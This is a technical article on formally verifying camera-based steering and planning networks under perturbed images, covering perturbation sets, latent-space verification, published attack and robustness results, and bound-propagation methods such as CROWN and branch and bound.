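# Verifying camera-based driving controllers under perturbed images, and extending latent models learned from clean data

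## What is verified, and what a certificate says

A camera-based driving controller is a neural network that takes an image from a vehicle's camera and computes a steering or braking command. Formally verifying such a controller means proving from the network's weights that the command stays within stated limits for every image in a stated set.

Controllers learn from recorded driving, but the camera later delivers images unlike the recorded ones. Motion blurs them, fog and darkness hide the lane markings, and somebody may alter them on purpose. A *perturbation* is any change to the image that leaves the correct command unchanged. An *adversarial perturbation* is one chosen to make the controller's output as wrong as possible. A *certificate* is a proof that the output stays within its limits for every image in a given set. The word has no regulatory meaning here. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher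 (2026) state in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that such a certificate does not approve a vehicle for road use and is at most one part of a safety case.

### From camera image to vehicle motion

PilotNet, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016, is the usual example of a steering controller. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues called it DAVE-2 in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) uses the name PilotNet. The network takes images from one front camera and has nine layers: a fixed layer that normalizes the pixel values, five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and three fully connected layers. It has about 250,000 parameters and runs at 30 frames per second. Its only output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters. The team used the inverse because the radius is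 infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive).

By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of human driving. They kept the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane and trained the network to minimize the mean squared difference between its command and the driver's. A network trained only on good driving doesn't learn to recover from mistakes, so they added shifted and rotated images that imitate a car off-center, each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

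No component of PilotNet outputs the lane's position. Bojarski and colleagues intended the convolutional layers to extract features and the last three layers to steer, but they note that these two functions can't be cleanly separated because the whole network is trained at once. An engineer therefore can't verify a lane detector and a steering rule separately, and must verify the whole function from pixels to steering command.

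The controller F takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and outputs a command F(x). In Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, x is an 80-by-64 grayscale image, with 5,120 pixel values. The command moves the vehicle, and the vehicle's new position determines the next image. This repeating cycle is called the *closed loop*.

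### The verification problem

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state the problem in a form that nearly all later work shares. Choose a set X of inputs and a set A of allowed outputs, and show that

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \in A.$$

A steering controller has one output, and A is normally an interval. Two numbers then decide the matter:

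$$F_{\min} = \min_{x \in X} F(x), \qquad F_{\max} = \max_{x \in X} F(x).$$

If both lie in A, so does every command in between. In Parameshwaran and Wang's example, X is a set of left-turn images, for which every command should be negative, so the property holds when F_max is below zero. Another common choice is to let X contain every image within a small distance of one recorded image, and let A be a narrow band around the correct command. Choosing X for real blur or darkness is a separate, hard problem.

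X usually contains infinitely many images, so a verifier cannot find F_min and F_max by running the network on each one. Many verifiers instead use bound propagation, which passes the whole set through the network's layers and computes bounds on the output.

### Tests, attacks and proofs

A driving test runs the system on chosen inputs. Bojarski and colleagues first tested PilotNet in simulation, on about three hours and 100 miles of recorded routes. They counted a virtual intervention whenever the car strayed more than a meter from the lane center, deducted six seconds for each, and reported the remaining share of the time as "autonomy", so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. On the road, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns, and covered ten miles of a multi-lane highway without intervention. NVIDIA later reported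 that a newer version averaged about 500 km of highway between disengagements. These results are good, but they cover only the images the car happened to encounter. Bojarski and colleagues end the 2016 paper by calling for methods to verify the network's robustness.

An attack searches X for an image that makes the command wrong. Finding one proves that the controller is not correct on all of X. If the attack fails, such an image may still exist, and a better search might find it.

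A proof covers all of X, including images that nobody has recorded or rendered. Ghalan and colleagues let a disturbance such as fog take any strength from none to full at each of 133 camera positions along a simulated road, and their verifier bounded the average steering deviation for all combinations in minutes. With ten strengths per position, 1,330 runs of the network would find the worst of the 10<sup>133</sup> combinations, because the criterion averages over positions and the worst combination is just the worst strength at each one. The number of combinations therefore somewhat overstates the proof's advantage over testing. The proof's real gain is that it also covers the strengths between those ten, where sampling alone gives no guarantee.

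### Three possible outcomes

A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample (an image in X whose command lies outside A), or leave it undecided.

Liu and colleagues define two criteria for judging verifiers. A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Certificates require soundness but not completeness, which many verifiers give up for speed.

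Fast verifiers compute a range of outputs that may be too wide but is never too narrow, so they may fail to prove a true property but never prove a false one. Suppose a controller may steer between −0.10 and 0.10, and its true range over X is −0.08 to 0.09, so the property holds. A verifier that computes the range −0.12 to 0.11 cannot prove the property, and it has no counterexample either, so the case stays undecided. If it had computed −0.09 to 0.10, which is still wider than the true range, it would have proved the property.

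Refutations are easier to trust than proofs because anyone can check a counterexample by running one image through the network. A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it, including how the verifier handles rounding errors, a problem Liu and colleagues' survey does not cover.

Published results do not always distinguish "refuted" from "undecided". Parameshwaran and Wang mark a property "SAT" if the tool proves it and "UNSAT" otherwise, so "UNSAT" may mean that the controller fails or only that the bound was too loose. The label "not certified" in Ghalan and colleagues has the same ambiguity. One of their networks drove cleanly in simulated fog and at night but was certified for neither. They showed that both cases were refutations, which no tighter bound could change, by finding specific disturbance strengths, position by position, at which the steering left its limit.

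### Latent variables and the variational autoencoder

Most combinations of 5,120 pixel values look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like roads. A verifier that lets each pixel vary independently therefore does much of its computation on images that no camera would produce. Many researchers instead describe an image by a few *latent variables*, written z, from which a learned model generates the image. The possible values of z form the *latent space*.

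One such model is the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE. It consists of two networks: an *encoder* E, which compresses an image into latent variables, and a *decoder* D, which turns latent variables back into an image. Training adjusts both together until the output image resembles the input. If that were the only requirement, the encoder could place images arbitrarily in the latent space, and a point halfway between two road images might decode to nonsense. To prevent this, a VAE's encoder outputs a small cloud of latent values for each image, and training pulls all the clouds toward a common center. Where clouds overlap, the decoder has to produce something close to both images, so nearby latent values come to give similar images.

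Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, turned this into a single quantity to maximize. The encoder defines a probability distribution q(z|x) over latent values, usually a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ; the decoder defines a distribution p(x|z) over images; and p(z) is a fixed starting distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. For each training image x, the objective is

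$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first part, the reconstruction term, measures how probable the original image is given a latent value drawn from the encoder's distribution. That value is z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width around its output image, a higher probability means a smaller squared pixel error.

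The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. For one Gaussian latent variable it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The divergence is zero for a cloud with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 3.8 for a tight, distant one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. Such a distant code increases the whole expression only where it improves the reconstruction by more than that. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image, which is intractable to compute directly for networks of this kind.

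Parameshwaran and Wang use eight latent variables, replace the standard Gaussian by a mixture of 16, and multiply the divergence term by 0.01, which strongly favors reconstruction. After training they attach the decoder to the front of the controller:

$$H(z) = F(D(z)), \qquad z \in C \;\Rightarrow\; H(z) \in A,$$

where C is a region of the latent space. The encoder helps them to choose C and then drops out. The verifier now has eight input numbers to deal with in place of 5,120.

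Verifying over latent values changes what the certificate covers. A proof holds only for the images in its set, which is now the *decoder range* (every image that D produces from the latent values in C). A decoder trained only on *clean data*, meaning driving images recorded without the perturbations in question, generates clean-looking roads. The certificate can then be correct but not apply to a blurred or darkened frame, because there may be no z in C that generates anything like it. Parameshwaran and Wang acknowledge that the reconstructions and latent regions in their basic method correspond "exclusively to clean data", and they retrain the VAE on perturbed images to go beyond this limit.

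### One frame and the closed loop

The statement x ∈ X ⇒ F(x) ∈ A concerns one image and one command. Passengers care whether the car stays in its lane, which depends on hundreds of consecutive commands, each of which affects later images.

In Bojarski and colleagues' simulator, each image after the first depends on the network's earlier commands. The simulator feeds a recorded frame to the network, uses a model of the vehicle's motion to compute where the resulting command would put the car, and shifts the next recorded frame to match that position before feeding it in. An error in the first command therefore changes the second image.

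A frame-level limit can therefore be too strict or too lax as a guide to driving. One very wrong command may have little effect if the next few correct it, while a small error that always points the same way carries the car out of its lane even though every frame passes. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst frame and found that this rejected networks that drove cleanly, so they switched to the average deviation along the road. Also, if X contains only views from near the lane center, a frame-level certificate no longer applies once the car has drifted.

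The notation can obscure which claim is being verified. Parameshwaran and Wang write their specifications with the "always" operator of temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, but their tool checks only the smallest and largest command over a set of single images. It does not model the vehicle or the passage of time. They leave the joint analysis of controller and vehicle to future work, and Liu and colleagues also exclude closed-loop safety from their survey.

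### The systems that researchers verify and the systems that companies build

Published proofs concern small steering networks and simulated braking systems. Ghalan and colleagues verified four steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units (a ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero). They trained each one to imitate a larger PilotNet-class network of about 107,000 units, which they did not verify because computing the bounds takes more computation as the network grows. The largest of the four is almost that large, so verifying a network of PilotNet's size may be close to feasible, at least when the set of images has only one free parameter at each camera position, as theirs did. Parameshwaran and Wang verified an NVIDIA-style network and the standard image network ResNet18 on small grayscale pictures from one simulated track.

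By 2020, PilotNet no longer produced a single steering value. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that outputs a desired trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from there to systems that fuse several cameras into a map of the surroundings, predict how the scene will develop, or take instructions in ordinary language. The verification problem would keep its logical form for these systems, but x would have to include several camera views, and often past frames and a route or an instruction as well, and A would become a region of acceptable trajectories instead of an interval.

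Guan and colleagues find many benchmark results for such systems but few formal guarantees, and they call formal verification of these high-dimensional policies "much less developed than empirical benchmarking". Their survey covers public work, and they acknowledge that companies may have unpublished safety evidence. The practical approach, in their view, is to leave the learned planner unverified and add a monitor that rejects plans outside a verified or rule-based safe envelope. However, they note that mathematical methods for computing such envelopes are still difficult to scale to planners that work from camera images in traffic.

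## Choosing the set of perturbed images

Before running a verifier, an engineer must define a *perturbation set* X, the set of perturbed images over which the proof must hold. Engineers usually build X by taking a recorded image x₀ with a known correct command and stating how far other images may differ from it.

A certificate for X also holds for every subset of X, which is a reason to choose a large set. But the worst command over a large set is at least as bad as the worst over any of its subsets, and a set that is too large contains images for which the required command is wrong. A controller that drives well then violates the property, so no verifier can prove that the property holds.

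Sets also differ in their number of free dimensions, which is how many numbers are needed to specify one image in the set. Parameshwaran and Wang, for example, use 80-by-64 grayscale images, each with 5,120 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

### The pixel ball

The set that verifiers use most lets every pixel move by at most a fixed amount ε:

$$B(x_0,\varepsilon)=\{x:\ |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

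The set is called a "ball" because it contains all images within distance ε of x₀, where distance is the largest change in any one pixel (the L∞ norm). Each pixel can change independently, so the set has 5,120 dimensions. Another version limits the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This version allows a large change in a few pixels or a tiny change in all of them.

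With ε = 8/255, about 0.03, each pixel can change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The ball then contains all sensor noise and every adversarial pattern up to that size, including patterns that no attack has found yet. It excludes any image in which even one pixel changes by more, so it leaves out darkness, thick fog and a sticker on the car ahead.

Enlarging the ball until it contains a night image does not help. Suppose asphalt has the value 0.5 in the clear image and 0.1 at night. Then ε must be at least 0.4, so every asphalt pixel may take any value from 0.1 to 0.9, regardless of its neighbors' values. Even if each pixel could take only its lowest or highest value, the ball would contain more than 10<sup>1541</sup> images, nearly all of which would look like static. No camera produces such images of a road, because neighboring patches of asphalt under the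 same light don't alternate between almost black and almost white.

A more serious problem than static is that the same ball contains images of realistic roads that require a different steering command. In one such image, the old marking has faded to 0.5, the value of asphalt, and a new marking at 0.8 runs a meter to its left. A controller that steers correctly on this image violates the property, so only a controller that largely ignores its input image could satisfy it.

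Ghalan and colleagues argue that we can learn nothing about real disturbances from a bound over a ball of this size. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a successful proof would cover the night image and every other image in the ball. But the proof can't succeed for a useful controller, and when it fails, we can't tell whether the night image contributed to the failure.

### Brightness, contrast and blur

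A parametric set replaces independent pixels by a formula with a few adjustable numbers. For brightness, the formula adds the same amount b to every pixel and cuts off values below 0 or above 1:

$$x(b)=\operatorname{clip}(x_0+b),\qquad b\in[-0.2,\,0.2].$$

Varying only the brightness of an image gives a set with one free dimension. Varying only the contrast also gives one free dimension, with x(c) = m + c(x₀ − m), where x₀ is the original image and m is its average pixel value. Setting c = 0.5 halves the difference between the road markings and the asphalt. Varying brightness and contrast together gives a set with two free dimensions.

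Motion blur averages neighboring pixels. In a simple horizontal version, each pixel becomes the mean of k pixels in its row, and k = 1 leaves the image unchanged. Parameshwaran and Wang use kernel sizes k from 1 to 6 and brightness changes between −0.2 and 0.2, and keep the original steering label for both. Since k is a whole number, each frame has only six blurred versions, and running the controller on all six checks every case without a proof. A verifier becomes useful when the blur varies continuously, for example when the set includes every weighted average of the six versions. This set has five free dimensions because the weights must add up to one.

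A brightness range of ±0.2 lies inside a pixel ball of radius 0.2, but it covers only a one-dimensional path through that ball. Changing b shifts all pixels by the same amount, so the difference between any two of them stays as it was in x₀, except where clipping reduces it. An adversarial pattern raises some pixels and lowers others. No value of b can raise one asphalt pixel by 0.01 and lower its neighbor by 0.01, even though b can change pixels by as much as 0.2.

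The effect on a controller can be just as different. Suppose the command is a weighted sum of the pixels, F(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Then, without clipping, the largest change in the command is

$$|b|\cdot\Big|\sum_i w_i\Big| \ \text{ for brightness},\qquad \varepsilon\cdot\sum_i |w_i| \ \text{ for the pixel ball}.$$

If half of a linear controller's 5,120 weights are 0.001 and half are −0.001, they sum to zero, so adding the same brightness to every pixel does not affect the steering. Changing each pixel by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the command by 0.16, which would break a steering limit of ±0.10. Real controllers are not linear, but a ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost any image, so the same cancellation can occur there.

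A formula must also match the condition it stands for, both in how the images look to a person and in the steering they produce. In Ghalan and colleagues' simulated night scenes, the headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker, and no single value of b does both. They also tried Koschmieder's formula for fog, which mixes the road's color with the fog's in each pixel, with the road's share falling exponentially with distance. Its only free parameter is a physical quantity, the density of the fog. The formula reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, so they abandoned the formula.

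### The segment between two images

Ghalan and colleagues then replaced the formula with a pair of images from the same camera position, one clear and one in fog, at night or in low sun. Their perturbation set is the straight segment between the two:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{cond}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad s\in[0,1].$$

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the condition at full strength at s = 1, so s is the only unknown for the verifier. Unlike a brightness range, the segment between the two images lets each pixel change by its own amount and in its own direction. If night darkens one asphalt pixel from 0.5 to 0.1 and the headlights brighten another from 0.5 to 0.7, their values at s = 0.5 are 0.3 and 0.6. Cropping and shrinking are linear, so blending the full camera images gives the same result as blending the small images that enter the network.

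The two images must differ only in the condition. The team considered ACDC, a dataset of real photographs taken in adverse weather, each paired with a matching clear view. But the two views come from separate drives, so the set would also include changes in viewpoint and traffic. They therefore used a simulator. Even there, rain did not work, because the simulator draws it with a random element that changes over time, which two fixed end images cannot represent.

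The images between the two ends of the segment are blends and may not match real weather. Suppose fog follows Koschmieder's formula and at full strength passes 80% of the light from the near road and 20% from the far road. The halfway blend passes 90% and 60%. A real, thinner fog that passes 90% from the near road would pass only about 47% from the far road, so the blend shows the far road too clearly. A certificate for the segment doesn't strictly cover that thinner fog. It also doesn't cover a night with oncoming headlights, or any fog unlike the one in the end image. Adding a second condition image gives a set with two free dimensions, which contains mixtures such as fog at night. Researchers can also learn a family of changes from data.

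### The localized patch

A patch set leaves most of the image alone and frees one region completely:

$$x=(1-M)\odot x_0+M\odot p,\qquad p_i\in[0,1],$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, the mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and p is any pattern whatsoever. A 16-by-16 patch covers 5% of the example image and has 256 free dimensions. It contains every sticker, reflection or splash of mud that fits in the square, but no change outside it, however faint.

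A 16-by-16 patch fits into an 80-by-64 image at 3,185 positions, and a certificate for one position doesn't cover the others. At some positions the patch hides the lane marking, and then even a careful human driver might not know the correct command. To prove a patch property, an engineer therefore has to decide where a patch could plausibly appear.

None of the sets described so far closely fits deliberate patterns of light and shade. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes "negative shadows", strips of sunlight that remain on the road when somebody blocks the light around them. The strips imitate real lane markings and lie beside and parallel to them. In a study with simulated driving videos, participants missed the attack 80% of the time on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. The shade around the strip changes the pixels too much for a small pixel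 ball to contain the pattern. No brightness range contains it either, because the strip itself stays bright. A patch large enough to cover both the strip and the shade would contain the pattern, but also an enormous number of patterns that sunlight could never produce. A tighter set would need only a few dimensions, for the position, width and angle of the lit strip and the darkness of the shaded areas around it.

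### What natural perturbations do to driving networks

Simulator tests give some idea of which sets of perturbed images are worth verifying. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 types of perturbation from the literature and kept 32 for testing. They dropped types that distort the road too much to be usable, such as rotations and mirror images. They defined five strengths for each remaining type, setting the strongest at the highest level where they could still make out the scene.

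Their driving network was a version of DAVE-2 (the PilotNet design) that controls throttle as well as steering. They trained it separately for two simulators, and without perturbations it completed all ten test roads in each. Every figure below is the share of 50 drives (ten roads at five perturbation strengths) that reached the end of the road.

| Perturbation | Udacity simulator | Donkey Car simulator |
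|---|---|---|
| Poisson noise | 100% | 98% |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 94% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| False colors | 24% | 82% |
| Shifted image | 20% | 64% |

Brightness and motion blur, two of the easiest sets to define, did relatively little harm. But the ranking of perturbations by harm differed between simulators. Snow stopped most drives in one simulator and almost none in the other, while contrast did the opposite. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to the simulators' different vehicle dynamics as a likely cause, and the networks were also trained on different images. An engineer therefore has to test their own controller to find out which conditions are dangerous for it, rather than rely on a list from another study.

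Some of the failures behind the low figures for shifted images could be sensible reactions to the car appearing off-center. A shifted image looks like the view from an off-center car, and NVIDIA trained PilotNet to answer such images with a different command. A shift may therefore not count as a perturbation that leaves the correct command unchanged. Changes of viewpoint need a set of images derived from camera geometry, with the correct command adjusted to match.

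In a second experiment, the team briefly retrained the network on perturbed images from new roads, then tested it on 15 other roads in simulated weather. The success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 35% to 78% in snow and from 5% to 85% under a dark sky. It also rose from 64% to 78% in clear conditions, so the additional roads probably account for part of the gain. Steering became less smooth in most conditions. Still, training on crude synthetic perturbations seems to help the network handle natural ones it wasn't trained on, at least in simulation.

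### What attacks do to driving networks

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) attacked two networks trained on 33,608 road images from a Udacity competition. One was a smaller competition entry and the other followed NVIDIA's design. In one test, the networks only had to choose between left, straight and right, and the attack could force any wrong choice on every test image. For the competition network, this took an L2 distance of 0.82, which is less than one step in 255 per color value if spread evenly over the 128-by-128 color image. The NVIDIA-style network required a distance of 121, which is more than half of the full range per color value.

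They also attacked the steering angle, on 100 images and only with the competition network. The squared error rose by a factor of 2.4 for the median image, by more than 20 for one image in ten, and by 69 at worst. These ratios make the change in steering seem larger than it is. In the example they print, a roughly thirtyfold rise in squared error corresponds to an angle of −2.25 degrees instead of −4.25. The test covered only single images, so it did not show whether a car would leave its lane.

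More recent attacks target planners that output whole trajectories. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the planner's weights and alters only the front camera's image, either by at most 8/255 per pixel or with a patch on another vehicle. The table gives the share of scenarios that ended in an at-fault collision. The clean rates differ between the two experiments, so only figures within a column are comparable.

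| Planner | Pixel changes: clean → attacked | Patch: clean → random → optimized |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 2.2% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 9.2% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 0.7% → 2.9% |

Random patches had almost no effect, while optimized patches in the same places raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate about tenfold. Attacks within the pixel ball also differed widely in effect. With the same limit of 8/255, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 1.0% under an older type of attack and 38.4% under Bouzidi and colleagues' own attack, so someone who tried only the older attack might have thought the ball harmless.

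The benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a planned trajectory against a recorded scene. The plan never changes the next camera image, so these results are not closed-loop.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, ran closed-loop tests of two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator on one 1,130-meter route with dense traffic. They disturbed only the cameras and left the other sensors working. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations, so 100 is perfect. They imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by interfering with a camera's stabilizer. With blur in every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. With blur in only one frame out of eleven, about twice a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70.

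Small pixel changes and simulated electromagnetic interference, which puts colored strips across the image, gave erratic results. Transfuser scored 1.1 with pixel changes of at most 4 in every fourth frame, but 21.6 when the limit was 8. Interfuser scored higher under some interference (100) than with clean cameras (74). Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends largely on whether a distortion covers something important. They report one score per setting, on one route, with no measure of spread, so chance may explain many of the differences. The collapse under continuous blur is too large and too consistent across both systems to dismiss as chance.

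### Matching the set to the threat

A parametric set or a segment fits weather and light best, provided that the controller reacts to the images in the set as it does to the real condition. For deliberate changes, the choice depends on what the attacker can access. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri separate digital threats, which alter the image data, from physical ones, which alter the scene. The pixel ball suits digital attacks, and the patch suits a physical attack such as sticking a printed pattern on a van.

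Choosing a set for adversarial perturbations requires knowing how the attack changes the image. An attacker who shakes the lens with sound produces blur, which a blur set describes far better than a pixel ball does. Electromagnetic interference produces colored strips, which need a separate formula.

The choice of radius ε for a pixel ball depends on an assumption about the attacker's motive. Chernikova and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over one of the car's control units and can forge messages from the camera. Such an attacker could send any image, so the limit ε applies only if the attacker wants to avoid being noticed by people or anomaly-detection software. There is also no natural safe value for ε. When Bouzidi and colleagues varied it for GTRS-Aug, the collision rate was already 30% at 2/255, reached 51% at 8/255 and hardly rose beyond that.

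A result for natural perturbations does not carry over to adversarial ones because the adversarial images lie outside the natural set. Neither successful drives in fog nor a proof over every strength of fog rules out an adversarial failure. The experiments with random patches show that a planner can be unaffected by ordinary clutter on the back of a van and still fail on one particular pattern of the same size. A proof over an adversarial ball covers only the natural perturbations inside that ball. A ball of radius 8/255 contains brightness changes of up to 0.03, but not the change from day to night.

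Two separate certificates don't add up to a joint one either. A controller may have one certificate for every image on the segment from day to night, and another for every pixel change of up to ε around the daytime image. Neither covers a small adversarial pattern at night. For that, the verifier needs the combined set

$$\{\,x(s)+\delta:\ 0\le s\le 1,\ |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

and all 5,120 pixels are free again.

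## Computing limits on the steering output

Once an engineer has chosen a perturbation set, a verifier has to compute limits that the command never leaves on that set. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work and where they go wrong. Its only input s is the strength of a disturbance, from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (full strength), and its output y is the deviation from the correct steering command:

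$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-0.5),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-s),\qquad y=0.5-h_1-h_2.$$

At any s, one unit outputs zero and the other outputs the distance between s and 0.5, so y = 0.5 − |s − 0.5|. The deviation rises from 0 at s = 0 to 0.5 at s = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at s = 1, so its true range is [0, 0.5]. Testing only the clear image and the full condition gives a deviation of zero both times and misses the worst value, at s = 0.5. Ghalan and colleagues report a trained steering network whose worst case also lies at an intermediate strength.

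### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation calculates a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the upper limit uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The ReLU then replaces negative limits with zero.

In the example, s − 0.5 and 0.5 − s both range from −0.5 to 0.5, so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting both from 0.5 gives y ∈ [−0.5, 0.5]. The upper limit is correct, but the lower limit should be 0. A deviation of −0.5 would need h₁ and h₂ to both equal 0.5, which would require s to be 1 and 0 at the same time. The calculation includes this impossible case because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on s.

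The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Its errors compound because at each layer it combines extreme values that can't occur together, then uses the resulting limits as input to the next layer. For a deep network trained without interval bounds in mind, the final limits are usually too wide to prove anything useful.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on the input by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output is z, and if u ≤ 0, it is zero. Neither case needs an approximation. Only an *undecided* unit, whose input can be negative or positive, needs one:

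$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. Both units in the example have l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so h₁ ≤ 0.5s and h₂ ≤ 0.5(1 − s). Adding these bounds cancels s and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5, so y ≥ 0. With α = 0, the lower lines give h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0, so y ≤ 0.5. The computed range [0, 0.5] equals the true range.

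CROWN, the method behind many current verifiers, does this for whole networks. It starts at the output and works backward, replacing each undecided unit by one of its two lines according to the sign of its weight, until it has a linear bound in the pixels, F(x) ≥ Σ wᵢxᵢ + c. Over a pixel ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of that bound is

$$\sum_i w_i x_{0,i}+c-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

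Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but the choice affects how tight the bound is. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two units, the example's upper limit is 0.5 + 0.5·|α₁ − α₂|. Equal slopes give the true value of 0.5, but slopes of 1 and 0 give 1, which is worse than plain intervals. Because every choice in this range is valid, a verifier can adjust thousands of slopes by gradient ascent without risking a false proof, a refinement called α-CROWN.

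In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) used a fixed slope of u/(u − l) in their tool Neurify. Their linear bounds were about half as wide as interval bounds on three small networks that classify handwritten digits.

The largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is −lu/(u − l), at z = 0. For the example's units the gap is 0.25, and it shrinks in proportion as the input interval narrows. Large perturbation sets therefore loosen the computed limits both by leaving more units undecided and by making each approximation worse.

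The example also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because its output curve bends in only one direction. The function ReLU(s − 0.25) − ReLU(s − 0.75) is flat, then rises, then is flat again. Its true maximum on [0, 1] is 0.5, but no choice of slope brings the computed limit below 0.5625. Later layers in a deep network multiply such errors. When Ghalan and colleagues compared networks with the same number of units, the deeper ones had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

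Layer normalization is harder to bound tightly than a ReLU because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input, and verifiers bound that division loosely. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore avoid it in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. Batch normalization avoids this problem because it uses fixed values after training.

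Linear relaxation takes more computation than intervals. To draw the lines, CROWN needs l and u for every undecided unit, and it computes them by repeating the backward calculation for each layer. The computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the network's depth, and tuning the slopes means repeating it many times.

### Splitting the problem

When a bound is too loose to settle a property, a verifier can use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem and bounds each part separately. The verifier drops the parts where it has proved the property, splits the others again, and stops early if it finds a counterexample.

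In the example, even plain intervals give the true output range once the input range is split. On s ∈ [0, 0.5], h₁ is zero and h₂ lies in [0, 0.5], so y lies in [0, 0.5]. The other half gives the same result. One cut is enough here because both units switch at 0.5. A cut at 0.4 instead gives [0, 0.4] for the left part and [−0.1, 0.5] for the right part, so the verifier has to split again. Cutting the right part at 0.7 gives [0.2, 0.5] and [0, 0.3], and the three parts together give [0, 0.5].

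Ghalan and colleagues use CROWN with input splitting because their segment between a clear and a degraded image has only one free number, the strength s, and splitting its range into a thousand parts is computationally feasible. For a pixel ball around an 80-by-64 image, halving the range of every pixel just once produces 2<sup>5120</sup> parts.

For pixel balls, verifiers therefore split undecided units. Each split divides the images into those for which the unit's input is at least zero and those for which it is at most zero, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each part. Splitting k undecided units can produce 2<sup>k</sup> parts, but a verifier rarely has to check them all, because a good bound settles many parts after a few splits.

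Each split adds a condition that CROWN's formula doesn't take into account. Take the part of the example where s − 0.5 ≥ 0. There h₁ equals s − 0.5, and a lower line of slope 0 for h₂ gives y ≤ 1 − s. Over the whole range [0, 1] the limit is 1, at s = 0, which this part excludes. Here the verifier could simply shorten the range of s, but in an image network the condition concerns a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, and no shorter range for single pixels expresses it. β-CROWN adds a multiple of the condition to the bound:

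$$y\ \le\ 1-s+\beta\,(s-0.5),\qquad \beta\ge 0.$$

In this part of the problem the added term is never negative, so the bound stays valid. With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every s. A slope of 1 for h₂ would also give 0.5 here, but larger networks generally need both adjustments. The verifier tunes β along with the slopes.

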